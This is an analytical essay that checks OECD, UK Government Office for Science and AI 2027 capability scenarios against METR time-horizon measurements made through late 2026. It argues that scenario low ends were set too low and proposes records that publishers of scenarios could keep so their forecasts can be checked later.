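The fastest scenario is still possible, but it projected slower progress for 2026 than actually occurred. Under the OECD's rule, the doubling time falls gradually from seven months and doesn't reach 3.6 months until the summer of 2028. Hobbs and colleagues did identify AI helping to build AI as a plausible cause of faster progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain at Anthropic, though it lacks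 decisive evidence. The speed-up began in October 2025, the month the OECD stopped collecting evidence.

### The British set of 2026

The British scenarios don't project task lengths, so the comparison relies on their written descriptions of AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which share the lowest capability score, AI still struggles with long, open-ended tasks in 2030 and cannot drive breakthroughs autonomously.

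By October, four months after the Government Office for Science published the scenarios, the part about breakthroughs was hard to defend. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on to show that many other problems are hard. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released an AI proof of another famous statement, the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI proved how few operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs in a standard model of computation.

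A defender of the low score can reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward it for every correct one. Nobody can check a housing policy or a new research direction in this way. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it in three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it had too little data from earlier years for a firm conclusion.

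METR's November tests support this reply. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a useful evaluation. So AI still struggles with some open-ended work, which is consistent with the low score. But a breakthrough in mathematics still counts as a breakthrough, because the score applied to all subjects, including those in which answers are easy to check.

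One number covers several claims, so a drafter who reads "1 out of 5" in Slow Burn can't tell that one claim has failed while another holds. Two capability scores, one for work that a computer can check and one for work that needs human judgement, would have described the autumn of 2026 better. They would also be more useful for guidance, since AI that finds software flaws but gives poor advice creates very different risks from AI that gives good advice but misses software flaws.

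### The British set of 2023

The first British set of scenarios has had longer to be tested. Its lowest level of capability, AI that only answers prompts under human supervision, was clearly too low. The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that AI systems had gone from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out longer tasks, and that they now reason before acting.

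In AI Disappoints, the scenario built on that low end, investors are also looking for the next big development. Instead, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. Investors could still lose interest by 2030, but AI would be far more capable than the scenario describes.

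Much of the rest still holds. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and they have. It warned that more general systems would become difficult to evaluate, a problem METR now faces routinely. It also said that if highly capable open models emerged, rules might have to cover anyone who develops or uses them, not only the original creators. Open-weight models have since come within a few months of the best closed ones.

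DeepSeek's January 2025 release is a more mixed case. The Chinese company trained a competitive model for a fraction of what its Western rivals spent. No scenario in the 2023 set covered this, but the set listed access to computing power, data and funding as the barriers that protected the leading companies, and described how smaller developers could disrupt the market if those barriers became less important. The set was weaker on American policy, which has since shifted from safety to growth.

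The authors broadly kept all five axes in 2026. This is a reasonable sign that the axes captured what mattered, but the authors were judging their own choices, with help from reviewers. A stricter test would be for someone outside the team to list the ten most important developments in AI since 2023 and ask where each belongs. Agents belong under capability, and DeepSeek under access. The investment boom has no obvious place in either set of axes, even though the Bank of England now treats a collapse in the value of AI companies as a separate danger.

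### Why the low ends failed first

The early date is only part of the explanation. The way officials made the sets did the rest.

The simplest reason scenarios fell behind events is the delay in publishing them. The OECD's lowest path allowed for one further doubling, which the best AI had already reached before the path was published. The first British set of scenarios came out 15 months after the date on its cover.

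Basing the low end on current systems has another weakness. Developers are usually testing more capable models than the public ones officials write about. METR's measurements also have gaps, and its standing page on time horizons includes a warning not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. "Today's level" in a government report is therefore already below the real level when officials write it down.

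The choice of trend mattered even more. Hobbs and colleagues used the long-run doubling time of seven months for software tasks. In August 2025, two months before they stopped collecting evidence, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Suppose the OECD had started from GPT-5's 137 minutes and simply continued the pace of 2025:

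137 × 2^(470/135) ≈ 1,530 minutes

This gives about 25 hours for 20 November 2026, 470 days after GPT-5 came out. A path that assumed no acceleration would have given more than twice the OECD's fastest figure. METR's revised starting point and its later estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023 give about 42 hours, very close to the work week that Faisal reports.

The right trend was harder to identify in October 2025 than it is in hindsight. The faster pace rested on a handful of models, and a cautious economist had good reason to prefer six years of data to eight months. But both trends were plausible, and the OECD could have included a path for each, since a scenario set is meant to cover that kind of uncertainty.

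The wish for balance also played a part. The OECD's set has two scenarios slower than the trend, one on it and one faster. If the trend is too slow, the whole set is too slow, even if the scenarios are evenly spaced around it. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that a stall was doubtful because some useful new algorithms were likely before 2030 and larger models would probably bring at least small gains. They kept the stall scenario because there wasn't enough evidence to rule it out.

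The planners were right to keep a scenario in which AI progress stalls, because progress could stop next year. Their mistake was to fix the level of capability at which it stalls. A stall defined as "no improvement on the best system available on the day you read this" tests a policy just as well and doesn't become outdated when better systems are released.

### Expecting too much

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. It gives dated figures, so readers can check it more easily than most scenarios.

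The first checks went badly for AI 2027. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The results included a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. Someone replied that AI 2027's fastest line reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would. Another reader pointed out that the scenario had the best AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August. The actual figure was about 75%.

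The doubt about the four hours was justified. At the end of 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours at 50% success. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio held for the best model in December, its horizon at 80% was just under an hour. Greenblatt had also thought very fast progress was possible, with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

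AI progress in 2025 was slower than enthusiasts thought it would be, and anyone who concluded this in August of that year was right. By February 2026, the best estimate was 12 hours. A scenario can look too fast at one check and about right at the next, so a single comparison is weak evidence for or against it.

By late 2026, AI had advanced more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, though the gap was small on benchmarks. Naam compared two estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with the length of those it completes inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate extrapolated from benchmark scores was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The estimate from the original AI 2027 scenario was 111 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 114 times longer than Google's. The scenario's estimate was therefore about three times the benchmark estimate, which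 puts benchmarks roughly six months behind the scenario at the current rate of doubling. On benchmarks, AI has still advanced faster than the OECD's fastest path.

On real work, however, Naam's figures imply that AI completes tasks of only about 12 minutes at 80% success inside OpenAI, and 9 minutes inside Google. Both are shorter than the 26 minutes at which the OECD's paths begin for that success rate, so on these figures alone, AI would not have passed even the lowest scenario. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or the METR trend would suggest.

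The two kinds of figures measure different things, because work inside a company is messier than METR's self-contained tasks and depends more on knowledge of the company. METR also found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Critics of Naam object, among other things, that some of the company tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

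The OECD defined its paths by the benchmark, so the benchmark is the fair test of whether AI is still following them. The company data may matter more for guidance, but neither measure covers what agents do in hospitals, which a drafter needs to know when deciding whether to warn hospitals about unsupervised agents.

Naam reports that AI 2027's leaders, in recent updates, still predict the scenario's central idea, a singularity, meaning runaway growth in AI's abilities, fairly soon. This is harder to check than a specific date. If forecasters can move the date with each update, outsiders need a record of the earlier dates to see how far it has moved.

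### What publishers could write down in advance

These comparisons cover three sets of government scenarios and one scenario by forecasters, mostly judged by one organisation's tests of one kind of work. They support the narrow conclusion that governments set the low ends of their ranges too low, and that a policy that works only in a slow scenario deserves suspicion. They provide no evidence yet about the high ends. They also don't show that a set of scenarios helps officials more when its range includes what happened, since a set could cover every possible level of capability and never change a decision.

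Better checks would take little effort if publishers prepared for them. Cotra's forecast is a good model because it named a measure, a date and a range, so readers could reassess it as new estimates came in. They couldn't have done so if Cotra had written only that AI would improve quickly. By March 2026 the forecast seemed much too low. If the November estimate of about 40 hours is right, the outcome was close to Cotra's 80th percentile with a month to go, so the forecast was too low, but by less than it had seemed.

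A government doesn't need to attach probabilities to its scenarios, which planners still argue about, to do something similar. It could publish a page with each set that records:

- the date when the authors stopped collecting evidence, and the best system they knew of;
- the measure they used, including the version of the test;
- the value that each scenario implies at the end of every year, and not only in 2030;
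- an observation that would show that events had left the range;
- the name of an outside body that will make the comparison, and when.

The yearly values would have revealed a weakness in the OECD's set of scenarios before publication. Its Slows and Accelerates paths don't differ by a factor of two until about July 2027, when Slows reaches 12 hours and Accelerates reaches 24. METR's confidence intervals are much wider than a factor of two, so for nearly two years nobody could have used the measure to tell a slowdown from an acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues could have added a second signpost that separates the two sooner, such as the share of AI research work that AI does.

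The axes also need a record. For each one, scenario writers could describe a real event that would move the score up or down by a point, so later readers know what a score of 3 meant. They could also keep a public list of important developments that fit none of the axes. Three or four entries of the same kind, such as swings in investment, would be a good reason to add an axis at the next revision.

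Tests change too, as METR's did in January and November 2026. Whoever makes the comparison should include at least one old model in each new round of testing. The OECD's starting point can be corrected now only because GPT-5 has a score on the January 2026 tasks, and a model can't be tested again once its developer has withdrawn it.
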